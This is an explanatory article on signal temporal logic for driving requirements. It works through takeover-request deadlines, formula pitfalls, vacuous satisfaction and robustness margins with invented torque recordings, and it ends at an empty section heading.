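# Signal temporal logic for specifying and monitoring driving behaviour and human-machine interaction

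## Requirements, recorded signals and the logic that connects them

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead or the torque a driver applies to the steering wheel. An engineer writes the requirement as a formula, and a program reports whether a recording meets it and usually by what margin. Two computer scientists introduced the language in 2004 with electronic circuits in mind, and researchers in automated driving adopted it later. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 review by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, found it to be the preferred logic for writing the rules of the road as formulas.

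Two ordinary requirements are that a driver must react within a few seconds when the car asks them to take over, and that a car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. A driving instructor in the passenger seat could judge most cases of either, but a program cannot judge any, because the wording doesn't specify what to compute.

"React" might mean touching the wheel, turning it with measurable force, pressing a pedal or looking up from a phone. These happen at different moments, and different sensors register them. "Within a few seconds" lacks both a number and a starting point, which could be when the software issues the request or when the driver can first hear the chime. "Safe" is even harder to define. A gap of 40 metres gives a car travelling at 15 metres per second about 2.7 seconds before it reaches the leading vehicle's current position, but only 1.1 seconds at 35 metres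 per second. Whether that is enough depends on how hard both vehicles can brake.

Official wording has the same gaps. An early summary of automation levels by SAE International, the engineering body whose terms the industry uses, defined a request to intervene as a notice that the driver should "promptly" begin or resume driving. A later table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's online guide *Level of Driving Automation*, calls for a response "in a timely manner". Lawyers can work with such phrases, but a formula needs a measurable condition and a deadline, such as "steering torque above a stated threshold, no later than four seconds after the request". Whoever writes the formula has to justify both on other grounds, because the logic does not supply them.

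### What a recording contains

A signal is a measured quantity as a function of time. A trace is the recorded values of all the signals over one drive, trial or simulation. For a takeover trial, the trace might hold the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the steering torque, the brake pedal position and an on/off signal that is on while the car asks the driver to take over. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a software library for checking STL formulas, represents a trace as a finite list of pairs (t₀, v₀), …, (tₙ, vₙ). The times t increase from zero, and each v gives the value of every signal at the time it is paired with.

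The sampling rate is the number of such pairs per second. At ten samples per second, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels three metres between samples, and the trace holds no direct information about those three metres. One option is to treat time as discrete, so that only the sampled instants exist. The other is to treat time as continuous and make an assumption about the signal between samples. Yamaguchi and colleagues hold each value constant until the next sample. Ničković (2008), in *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties*, interpolates between samples and adds points where the samples are too sparse for the threshold in question.

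The method used to estimate a signal between samples can change the verdict. Suppose a driver must press the brake pedal past 10% of its travel within four seconds, and the trace shows 8% at 3.95 seconds and 18% at 4.05 seconds. Linear interpolation puts the crossing at 3.97 seconds, which meets the requirement, but holding the last value puts it at 4.05 seconds, which is too late. Faster sampling reduces this problem but does not remove it. Ničković illustrates how a small shift in the sampling points can make a recording miss a zero crossing.

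A recording of traffic contains many vehicles, so a requirement must also specify whose behaviour it describes. That vehicle is called the ego vehicle. "Gap" then means the gap in front of the ego vehicle, and the speeds of the other vehicles are additional signals, which a real car estimates from its own sensors. Ten cars on a stretch of motorway give ten different traces, one for each choice of ego vehicle, and the same gap may count as a safe following distance for the car behind and a close call for the car in front.

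Whether a requirement on the driver makes sense depends on how much of the driving the vehicle does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). At Levels 1 and 2 the system assists, for example by keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead or by controlling both steering and speed, while the driver constantly watches the road and supervises the system. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association of carmakers, explains that the driver then has no duty to monitor the road but must always be available to resume driving when the system requests it. This takeover request matters most at Level 3 because the driver may legitimately have been doing something else when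 it arrives.

In the standard's Level 3 sequence, the system drives until a failure occurs or the car leaves the conditions the system is designed for, and then the person takes over. If the person does not take over, the vehicle may fall back on a strategy such as stopping in its lane. At Levels 4 and 5, the design does not rely on a person to step in.

SAE International notes that these levels describe the person's expected role. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control at Level 1 still has the role of driver. Engineers can therefore use a system's level to decide which requirements to write about the person, but only a recording can show whether the person met them.

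### From the order of events to their timing and size

STL descends from a logic for computer programs. Before the late 1970s most work on program correctness dealt with programs that start, compute a result and stop, so that correctness was a relation between input and output. An operating system has no final result, and for such a program halting is a fault. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed to state correctness in terms of how a program's state develops over time, and built the account on two notions. Invariance means that a property holds throughout every execution. Eventuality means that whenever a situation φ arises, a situation ψ follows sooner or later:

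for every time t₁ there is a time t₂ ≥ t₁ such that, if φ holds at t₁, then ψ holds at t₂.

Pnueli's example of an eventuality was an operating system that grants every request it receives. Of the two driving requirements, keeping a safe distance is an invariance and answering a takeover request is an eventuality.

Time in Pnueli's model is a count of execution steps, and the 1977 paper expressly leaves aside whether a response comes within microseconds, 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the formalism that grew out of this work, keeps that restriction, so only the order of events matters. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of a car that must slow down whenever a pedestrian is on the road, until she reaches the pavement. Order is enough for that rule, but a takeover also needs a time limit, since a driver who takes the wheel an hour after the request has still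 responded eventually. LTL formulas also describe infinite executions, and no finite recording can refute "eventually", because the response could still come after the recording stops.

*Timed temporal logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues) dates the addition of timing constraints to the early 1990s. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each temporal operator, so that "eventually" becomes, for example, "at some moment between 0 and 4 seconds from now". The bound makes the requirement both stricter and refutable, because four seconds of recording after the request are enough to show whether the requirement was met.

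*The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (Alur, Feder and Henzinger, 1996) considers formulas such as "every p is followed by a q precisely 5 time units later". If a language with continuous time can express such formulas, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given formula is satisfiable, meaning that some behaviour could meet it. The paper therefore defines metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which forbids intervals that consist of a single point. "Exactly 5" must be replaced by an interval such as "more than 4.9 and less than 5.1", or a still narrower one. Satisfiability is then decidable, though deciding it can take a very large amount of computation in the worst case. MITL easily expresses the typical requirement "every p is followed by a q within 3 time units", which has the same form as the takeover requirement.

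Excluding single-point intervals loses little for driving, because nobody needs a driver to react at exactly 4.000 seconds. The undecidability concerns reasoning about all possible behaviours, which a program that reads one finished recording never has to do. Yamaguchi and colleagues use a definition of STL that permits single-point intervals.

MTL and MITL formulas are built from propositions, such as "the driver is holding the wheel" or "the gap is safe", whose truth values at each moment someone must work out beforehand. In 2004, Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković, at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, introduced STL, which adds predicates to a bounded part of MITL. These predicates are numerical comparisons on real-valued signals, such as "speed is below 30 metres per second". Each one turns a real-valued signal into a true/false signal, to which the temporal operators apply as before. The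 formula now includes the numbers that define "safe" or "react", so readers can see and dispute them.

The 2004 paper addressed a problem in circuit design, not driving. Designers of digital chips already had tools that checked simulations against formal properties, but designers of analog circuits, whose signals are voltages and currents, had much less to work with. Ničković describes engineers using waveform calculators and hand-written scripts that they could rarely reuse. Simulating a few nanoseconds of circuit behaviour could take hours or days, and one circuit in the thesis took 336 hours. In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, Maler credits a conversation with Yaron Wolfsthal about FoCs, a property checker that IBM had developed for digital systems, just before the project began. The project aimed to do the same for continuous signals, so that people could write a property once,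 have the checking program generated automatically, and avoid classifying traces by eye. Maler and Ničković tried a prototype on traces from Simulink, a widely used simulation package.

In a later example, Maler and Ničković consider a signal x whose absolute value must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger rises, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. They had circuits in mind, but if x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane and the trigger is the moment at which a driver takes over, the same formula describes a driver who steadies the car in time and keeps it steady. The numbers are harder to transfer, because a driver's reaction has no equivalent of the table of threshold voltages that came with the memory interface Ničković later checked.

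### One recording or every possible behaviour

There are two quite different things one can do with a formula once it exists. Verification asks whether every behaviour that a system can produce meets it. Model checking, the best-known automatic method, explores the entire state space of a mathematical model of the system. Monitoring evaluates the formula on one trace at a time. Ničković puts the contrast in terms of sets. Let L(S) be the set of all behaviours of the system S, and L(φ) the set of all behaviours that satisfy the formula φ. Verification establishes that

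L(S) ⊆ L(φ),

while monitoring establishes, for a single trace w, whether

w ∈ L(φ).

Verification gives the stronger result, but it is seldom possible for a car in traffic. Maler says it requires a very faithful model of the system, formal requirements that accurately separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and a system small enough for the computation to finish. Some hardware and software components meet these conditions. Most physical systems do not, because their models are useful approximations and nobody has a complete list of requirements for them. A human driver makes the first condition even harder to meet, because the model must also faithfully represent how someone who has been reading for twenty minutes responds to a chime.

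A monitor treats the system as a black box and needs no model of it. Maler stresses that the procedure is the same whether a trace comes from a simulation or a real system. A monitor can therefore check the same formula on a simulated drive, a session in a driving simulator and a log from the road, provided that all three record the signals the formula uses. It can work offline, on a finished file, or online, while the data arrive. Ničković compares offline monitoring to reading an aircraft's flight recorder after a crash.

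A monitor evaluates only the traces it receives, so it does not cover everything the system might do. In Maler's division of labour, choosing those traces is someone else's responsibility. If the signals are accurate, a single violation refutes the claim that the system always meets the requirement, but a satisfied formula establishes only that this one trace met it. Two hundred satisfied takeover trials may be good evidence about the next driver, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the experimenters chose the drivers and situations, not on the monitor. The evidence is weaker if the car never issued a takeover request in some of those trials, because a requirement about responses to requests then holds trivially.

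A verdict also depends only on the recorded signals. If the formula defines "react" as steering torque above a threshold, a driver who leans on the wheel while still looking at a phone meets this definition, but a driver who sees the hazard, judges the car's course to be right and keeps still does not. The verdict also does not explain why a response was late. The chime may have been too quiet, or the driver may have been asleep.

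A trace can satisfy every formula in a set and still show dangerous driving that nobody thought to exclude, and it can violate a formula and be harmless. The field's terminology makes this easy to forget. In formal methods, a "safety specification" is any requirement that something undesired never happens, whether or not it is dangerous. Mehdipour and colleagues warn that "stay in lane at all times" counts as one, although changing lanes is often acceptable. A reported violation of a safety specification may therefore refer to a near collision or to an ordinary lane change before a left turn.

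Finally, a small change in a signal near the threshold can reverse a yes-or-no verdict. Ničković draws two signals that stay close together throughout, but only one satisfies the requirement "always above zero". A measurement error could easily account for the difference between them. Most current tools therefore also report robustness, a signed number that measures how far the trace is from changing the verdict.

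## Writing a timed requirement as a formula

Whether a monitor reports a yes-or-no verdict or a margin, it needs a formula with an exact meaning. A grammar fixes which expressions count as formulas, and a truth condition for each kind of expression fixes what it means. The grammar in *mstlo* (2026), a paper on checking signals as they arrive, is typical. With the inequality turned round, it reads:

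φ ::= true | f(x) ≥ c | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

The bars separate the forms a formula can take. The predicate f(x) ≥ c compares a constant c with a quantity f that depends on the signals x at a single moment. This quantity could be the speed, or the gap minus the safe gap. The other expressions combine smaller formulas into larger ones, to any depth. Each formula is true or false at every time t of a trace, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0.

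| Formula | True at time t if | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ c | the comparison holds at t | the driver applies at least 2 N·m of torque to the wheel |
| ¬φ ("not") | φ is false at t | the gap is not safe |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ("and") | φ₁ and φ₂ are both true at t | the car is fast and the gap is short |
| G[a,b] φ ("always") | φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b | the gap stays safe for the next 10 seconds |
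| F[a,b] φ ("eventually") | φ is true at one or more moments from t + a to t + b | the driver brakes within 4 seconds |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ ("until") | φ₂ is true at some moment t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ₁ is true from t until t′ | the automation stays engaged until the driver steers, which happens within 4 seconds |

The grammar does not need G and F because they are abbreviations. F[a,b] φ stands for true U[a,b] φ, and G[a,b] φ stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, since a condition always holds if there is no moment when it fails. "If φ₁ then φ₂", written φ₁ → φ₂, stands for "not φ₁, or φ₂", so it is true whenever φ₁ is false.

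Many driving rules need only the G operator. *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for automated driving (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), uses it to require that the ego vehicle not collide, stay within the drivable area and keep a minimum distance from vehicles ahead. Its conditions apply "for every vehicle i". The grammar has no such expression, but for a known list of vehicles it is shorthand for joining the conditions for each vehicle with "and".

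### The takeover request

In an invented recording with one sample per second, the car issues a takeover request at 2 seconds, and the driver gradually applies torque to the wheel.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque (N·m) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Request starts | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

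The requirement is that the torque must reach 2 N·m within four seconds of any request that starts in the first four seconds:

G[0,4](request starts → F[0,4] torque ≥ 2).

The four-second deadline is an example, not a legal limit. The interval attached to F is measured from the start of the request, not from the start of the recording.

The formula is easiest to evaluate from the inside out. The predicate torque ≥ 2 is false up to 5 seconds and true from 6 seconds on. The subformula F[0,4] torque ≥ 2 is therefore false at 0 and 1 seconds, but no request starts at those moments, so the implication is true. A request starts at 2 seconds, and the window from 2 to 6 seconds contains the torque of 2.6 N·m, so the implication is true there too. It also holds at 3 and 4 seconds, so the trace meets the requirement.

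With a three-second deadline, the window after the request runs only from 2 to 5 seconds. The highest torque in it is 1.4 N·m, so the trace violates the requirement. Lowering the threshold to 1 N·m would make the trace satisfy the requirement again, because 1.4 N·m would then count as a response. An engineer therefore has to justify the deadline and the threshold together.

Researchers face a similar choice when they define takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports that the standard ISO 21959:2020 measures it from the request to the start of manual driving, while other work measures it from the request to the driver's first conscious input. The review uses the second definition, but a torque threshold is only a proxy for that input.

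A deadline requirement has the general form G(trigger → F[0,d] response), and it applies to machines as well as people. *Testing “it” in an open world assumption* (Fainekos, 2023) uses this form to require that cruise control be off within time τ of the command to turn it off.

### Variants of the deadline requirement

A driver who jerks the wheel once and lets go meets the requirement as it stands. To make the response last two seconds, the engineer puts a G inside the F:

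G[0,4](request starts → F[0,4] G[0,2] torque ≥ 2).

The example trace also meets this, with values of 2.6, 3.0 and 3.1 N·m at 6, 7 and 8 seconds. Maler and Ničković need the same nesting to specify a signal that must settle within a deadline and then stay settled.

The window [0,4] includes the moment of the request, so a driver who happens to be pushing on the wheel already meets the requirement without reacting to anything. Replacing F[0,4] by F[1,4] does not solve this, because a driver who pushes throughout also pushes between 1 and 4 seconds. Ruling out early torque takes a condition of its own:

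G[0,4](request starts → (G[0,1] torque < 2 ∧ F[1,4] torque ≥ 2)).

A similar pair of conditions appears in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), where another vehicle has to brake hard, but not immediately, to create a dangerous situation for the ego vehicle. The formula F[0.8,2] G[0,1] acceleration < −3.5 m/s² requires a full second of hard braking, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scenario. A separate clause, G[0,0.6] ¬G[0,0.3] acceleration < −2 m/s², prevents sustained braking early on, but its inner G still permits acceleration to dip below −2 m/s² for less than 0.3 seconds.

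Requirements on the order of two events often need "until". If the automation must stay engaged until the driver has taken the wheel, the formula is

G[0,4](request starts → (engaged U[0,4] torque ≥ 2)).

Now suppose the automation switches off at 6 seconds, the same sample at which the torque first exceeds 2 N·m. Yamaguchi and colleagues define "until" to require its left-hand side to hold up to, but not at, the moment when the right-hand side becomes true, so the trace meets the requirement. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) requires the left-hand side to hold at that moment too, so under its definition the trace violates the requirement. Anyone who moves a formula between tools has to check which definition each tool uses.

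All of these formulas allow the driver to steer without a request. In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues distinguish a response property, which allows effects without causes, from a precedence property, which allows causes without effects. "The automation may disengage only after a request" is a precedence property. It is simplest to write with past-time operators, which some versions of STL include. If O[0,10] means "at some moment in the last 10 seconds", the formula is G(automation disengages → O[0,10] request starts).

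The trigger "request starts" also needs a definition, because the car records only whether the request is on or off. Yamaguchi and colleagues define the start of a condition as the first sample at which it is true after being false. If the trigger were "request is on", a new deadline would begin at every sample while the request lasted. If a driver took the wheel briefly after one second and then let go, and the request continued for several more seconds, the driver would meet the requirement with "starts" but violate it with "is on".

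Starts are easy to get slightly wrong. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, test the requirement that a car that shifts into first gear must stay there for 2.5 seconds. With g₁ for "in first gear", their formula is

G[0,27.5]((¬g₁ ∧ F(0,0.04] g₁) → G[0,2.5] g₁).

The trigger is true when the car is not in first gear but will shift into it within 0.04 seconds. The window [0,2.5] includes that same moment, when g₁ is still false, so the formula as printed is false for every shift into first gear, however long the car stays there. Starting the window at 0.04 seconds fixes the formula.

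### What changes when G and F trade places

Suppose a car records whether the driver's eyes are on the road. The formula G[0,60] F[0,10] eyes on road means that, at every moment in the first minute, the driver is looking at the road or will do so within 10 seconds. F[0,60] G[0,10] eyes on road means that at some point in that minute the driver begins an unbroken 10-second look. A driver who glances up for one second in every eight satisfies only the first formula, while one who watches the road for the first 10 seconds and then reads a phone satisfies only the second.

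The difference between what a car does and what it could do can be easy to miss in an English requirement. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle that must always be able to return to the right-most lane within 5 seconds. Translating this as G F[0,5] in right-most lane is an easy mistake. That formula requires the car to actually visit the lane every few seconds. A trace records only the drive the car made, but the ability to return depends on other drives it could have made.

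An implication that works inside G usually fails inside F. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise the requirement that a car's speed v must exceed 100 at some moment within the first 30 seconds and then remain above it for 20 seconds. One answer was

F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20] v > 100),

which is true of every possible drive. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment and F needs no more. If there is no such moment, the car stays above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, and the implication is true at time 0. The correct formula is F[0,30] G[0,20] v > 100. One of the paper's own test requirements has the same flaw: its English version joins two conditions with "and", but its formula puts an implication inside F.

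Nested intervals add up, which makes it hard to see how two formulas interact. Melani and colleagues discuss two requirements on an angle a in a railway system:

G[3,50] F[5,20] a ≥ 80

G[10,60](a ≥ 80 → G[20,40] a < 60)

No signal satisfies both requirements, although each looks reasonable on its own. The first is equivalent to G[8,55] F[0,15] a ≥ 80, so the angle must reach 80 at some time s between 10 and 25. The second then requires the angle to stay below 60 from s + 20 to s + 40, but the first requires it to reach 80 again between s + 20 and s + 35.

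### How much recording a formula needs

The horizon H is the number of seconds of trace, counted from the moment of evaluation, that are enough to settle a formula in every case. Yamaguchi and colleagues compute it from the formula's structure. For the operators used here, their rules give:

H(f(x) ≥ c) = 0

H(¬φ) = H(φ)

H(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = max(H(φ₁), H(φ₂))

H(G[a,b] φ) = H(F[a,b] φ) = b + H(φ)

H(φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂) = b + max(H(φ₁), H(φ₂))

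The horizon is the largest sum of upper bounds along any chain of nested operators. For the takeover requirement it is 4 + 4 = 8 seconds, the length of the recording. If the response must last two seconds, the horizon is 10. The eight-second trace is still long enough to decide whether that version holds, because its only request starts at 2 seconds and the driver has held the wheel long enough by 8. The horizon allows for the worst case, in which a request comes at 4 seconds and the driver answers at 8.

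Sometimes the recording ends before the interval does. Dokhanchi and colleagues cut every interval off at the end of the trace. *ScanSTL* (2026), a paper on fast evaluation, does the same and assigns a fixed value to any window that contains no samples. Cutting intervals off always produces a verdict, but that verdict can wrongly fail or wrongly pass the driver. If the takeover recording stopped at 5 seconds, the shortened F window would contain no torque above 2 N·m, and the driver would fail despite having one second left to respond. If instead the response had to last three seconds, the full recording would show only two, from 6 to 8 seconds, and the driver would pass because the shortened G window would cover only those two.

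A more cautious monitor gives a third verdict, which *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls "unknown", whenever the data so far leave the result open. Both shortened cases would receive this verdict. A monitor that reads data as they arrive can either wait for the full horizon before reporting anything or report as soon as no later data could change the result. *mstlo* supports both approaches. With the three-second deadline, the second approach would report the violation at 5 seconds, two seconds before the horizon.

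Engineers can also avoid the problem by shortening the outer interval. The simulations by Dokhanchi and colleagues last 30 seconds, and their gear requirement applies to shifts in the first 27.5, which leaves 2.5 seconds to check the last one. However, the formula then doesn't check triggers that occur after the shortened interval. In the takeover example, a request that started at 5 seconds would fall outside G[0,4], so the trace would meet the requirement even if the driver never touched the wheel.

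### Requirements met because nothing happened

That last verdict is an example of vacuous satisfaction, in which a trace meets a requirement only because the requirement's trigger never occurred in the time span the formula checks. An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a log without takeover requests meets every deadline requirement about them.

To detect this, Dokhanchi and colleagues test a further formula, which states that the trigger never occurs. For the takeover requirement it is

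G[0,4] ¬(request starts).

A trace that satisfies this formula provides no information about the driver's response. Someone who searched the whole recording would find the request at 5 seconds, outside the relevant interval, and wrongly conclude that the requirement had been tested. The method therefore calculates an effective interval for each trigger, the times at which it can affect the verdict, by adding up the intervals of the operators around it. In G[1,2](p → G[4,6](q → F[0,2] r)), for example, the trigger q matters only from 5 to 8 seconds.

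They applied the test to simulated runs of an automatic transmission. For the requirement on first gear, 1,994 of 2,000 runs contained no shift into first gear in the effective interval. For a companion requirement about shifts from second gear to first, the figure was 1,989 of 2,000. The flaw in the printed formula does not affect these counts, which depend only on the triggers. The runs came from a search for violations, so the counts do not measure how often real cars change gear, but they do show that only a few of 2,000 tests may bear on the requirement.

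A pass rate should therefore come with the number of traces in which the trigger occurred. In a planned experiment, the engineer can also add F[0,4] request starts as a separate requirement, so that a trial without a request fails. This requirement would be a mistake for ordinary commutes, in which the car may never have had a reason to hand over control.

### What plain STL cannot express

A predicate compares values at one moment, and the temporal operators combine only the resulting truth values, so plain STL cannot carry a number from one moment to another. For example, it cannot express "Within four seconds of the request, the driver must slow down by at least 5 metres per second", because that requires comparing a later speed with the speed at the time of the request.

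Boufaied and colleagues classified signal requirements by type and examined which types three logics can express. STL can express thresholds, deadlines and limits on overshoot (how far a signal goes past its target). It cannot limit the height of a spike or the amplitude of an oscillation, or require a signal to rise steadily towards a target, because these requirements compare values at different moments. An extension called STL\* adds an operator that freezes a signal's value for later use. Signal first-order logic, which has explicit variables for times and values, can express every type in the classification, but checking its formulas takes far more computation. Boufaied and colleagues knew of no tool that could check them.

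The usual remedy is to compute an extra signal before the monitor runs. If the log contains a signal "speed at the latest request", the requirement to slow down becomes an ordinary predicate on the difference between two signals. Rates of change help in the same way, and cars commonly record acceleration already, but rates of change are not always enough. A spike in steering angle could be defined as a fast turn one way followed shortly by a fast turn back, but Boufaied and colleagues show two curves that both fit such a definition, only one of which reaches the required height.

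How much this matters depends on the requirements. Boufaied and colleagues classified all 41 requirements for a satellite's attitude control system, and only two concerned spikes or oscillations. The rest concerned thresholds, relations between signals, and order, and plain STL can handle most of them once the extra signals exist. Requirements on drivers may well differ, since they often concern totals and habits.

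The requirement "eyes off the road for at most 12 seconds in any minute" limits a total. G and F can limit the longest single glance away from the road, but not the sum of many short ones. With one sample per second, an engineer could in principle write that every possible choice of 13 samples in the minute includes at least one with the eyes on the road, but there are more than five trillion such choices. The practical solution is to add a running total as an extra signal. An extension called cumulative-time STL builds such totals into the logic.

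Counting has a similar difficulty. To forbid three lane changes within 60 seconds, one might write

G ¬(change ∧ F(0,60](change ∧ F(0,60] change)).

However, each interval starts at the previous lane change, so this formula also forbids changes at 0, 50 and 100 seconds, even though no 60-second period contains all three. A correct version has to list the ways of dividing 60 seconds between the two gaps. Using a signal that counts lane changes over the last minute reduces the requirement to G(count ≤ 2), but the rule for what counts as a lane change is then in the program that computes the signal, and a reader of the formula cannot see it.

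## Robustness: how far a recording is from breaking a requirement

Two traces can get the same verdict with very different margins. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) draw two signals that both meet the requirement that whenever a signal drops to −10, it must rise to 10 within 2 time units. When they add a little random noise to one of the signals, it fails. Fainekos later gave the robustness of the two original signals as 5 and 0.5.

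Robustness, written ρ, is positive if the trace meets the formula and negative if the trace violates it. The signals can change by up to |ρ| without reversing the verdict.

### The rules

A program computes robustness the same way it computes a yes-or-no verdict, starting with the innermost parts of the formula and working outwards. At each moment, it gives each part a number instead of a truth value.

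| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ c | f(x(t)) − c |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ → φ₂ | the larger of −ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the largest value, over all t′ from t + a to t + b, of min(ρ(φ₂, t′), smallest ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t up to but not including t′) |

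The robustness of a whole trace is its robustness at time 0. In continuous time, a signal can approach an upper or lower limit without reaching it, so papers write "supremum" and "infimum" where the table has "largest" and "smallest". *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) calls this max/min definition of robustness the most common in testing and monitoring.

Donzé and Maler (2010) derive the rules from ordinary logic in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. If true is +1 and false is −1, then "not" is a change of sign, "and" is a minimum and "or" is a maximum. For example, "true and false" is min(+1, −1) = −1, which is false. To get robustness, one replaces the +1 or −1 of each predicate with its margin and keeps the other rules.

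The rules also apply to margins. A predicate's margin is the signal's distance from the threshold, and it is negative when the predicate is false. Negating a condition keeps the threshold the same and reverses the sign of the margin. Two conditions joined by "and" fail as soon as either fails, so their combined margin is the smaller of the two. G joins all the moments in a window with "and", so its margin is the smallest in that window. Yamaguchi and colleagues show this with two runs of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. The robustness is +0.048 for one run and −0.198 for the other, so the outputs peaked at 1.052 and 1.298.

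F is an "or" over every moment in the window. Making it false would require making the condition false at every moment, including the best one, so its robustness equals that of the condition at the best moment.

The formula "φ₁ until φ₂" holds if φ₂ holds at some moment t′ in the window and φ₁ holds up to then. Both conditions must be met, so the value for each t′ is the minimum of φ₂'s robustness at t′ and φ₁'s robustness at every moment up to then. One such t′ is enough, so the formula's robustness is the maximum of these values over the window.

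The engineer chooses the function f, which determines what the margin measures. Chang and colleagues first measured violations of the rule "stay within the drivable area" by the area of the car's outline that lay outside. But once the whole car has left the road, the area outside stays the same no matter how much further the car goes, so they added the square of the car's distance from the drivable area. Their score measures only violations, so it is zero for any car fully on the road, whether in mid-lane or touching the edge.

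### The takeover recording

The takeover requirement, with its four-second deadline, is

G[0,4](request starts → F[0,4] torque ≥ 2).

The request starts at 2 seconds. The predicate "request starts" has no margin to measure, so its value is +∞ when it is true and −∞ when it is false. The table gives the remaining values in N·m, first for this deadline and then for a three-second one. G requires the implication to hold only from 0 to 4 seconds.

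| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torque ≥ 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| F[0,4] torque ≥ 2 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | | | | |
| Implication, 4 s deadline | +∞ | +∞ | **0.6** | +∞ | +∞ | | | | |
| F[0,3] torque ≥ 2 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | | | | |
| Implication, 3 s deadline | +∞ | +∞ | **−0.6** | +∞ | +∞ | | | | |

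No request starts at 0, 1, 3 or 4 seconds, so the negated trigger is +∞ at those times. This is larger than any torque margin, so the implication is also +∞. At 2 seconds the negated trigger is −∞, so the implication takes the value of F. The final step is to take the minimum of each implication row, which is +0.6 N·m for the four-second deadline and −0.6 N·m for the three-second one.

Each result depends on a single sample, the highest torque reached by the deadline. With four seconds allowed, that is the 2.6 N·m at 6 seconds. With three seconds, it is the 1.4 N·m at 5 seconds. The torque at 8 seconds could be 30 N·m without affecting either result. A driver who reached 2.6 N·m only one second after the request and held it would also get +0.6, because this kind of robustness measures how strongly the driver responded, not how early.

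Changing the threshold shifts the result by the same amount. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 N·m raises the result from −0.6 to +0.4. *Unfolding Continuous Time* (2026) states the general property that weakening a formula by ε raises its robustness by ε, and strengthening it by ε lowers its robustness by the same amount.

The choice between the two definitions of "until" also affects the robustness value. If the automation must stay engaged until the driver steers but switches off at 6 seconds, the looser definition, used in the table, gives +0.6. The stricter definition rules out the candidate at 6 seconds and gives −0.6, the value of the candidate at 5 seconds. Donzé and Maler use the stricter definition for truth values but the looser one for robustness, so under their definitions, taken literally, this trace violates the requirement yet has positive robustness.

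### Why the trigger is infinite

Many logs store a yes/no signal as 1 or 0. Treating "request starts" as an ordinary predicate, such as "request signal ≥ 0.5", would give it a margin of +0.5 or −0.5. The takeover recording would then have a robustness of +0.5 for the four-second deadline and −0.5 for the three-second one. Both numbers come from how the log stores the request, not from the driver's torque.

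Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the same effect with a request signal and a grant signal, both with a threshold of 3. Every request must lead to a grant within 5 time units. In one trace, the request is 1 above its threshold and the grant falls 2 short. The ordinary rules give a robustness of −1, because the smallest change that repairs the trace is to lower the request signal until it no longer counts as a request. For a takeover, this would mean that the driver's score depended on how close the car's request was to not counting as one.

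To fix this, they divide the signals into inputs and outputs and hold the inputs fixed. A predicate that depends only on inputs then gets a robustness of +∞ if its margin is positive and −∞ otherwise. They call the result output robustness. In the example it is −2, because the grant falls short by 2.

If no request occurs in the period that the formula checks, the output robustness is +∞. This is correct, because no change in the driver's torque could cause a violation, but it also gives vacuous satisfaction the best possible score. A single trial without a request would make the average over an experiment infinite. To identify such trials, Yamaguchi and colleagues define a second number, input vacuity, which measures how far the inputs are from triggering the requirement. It is zero for a trace that triggers it.

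### What the number guarantees

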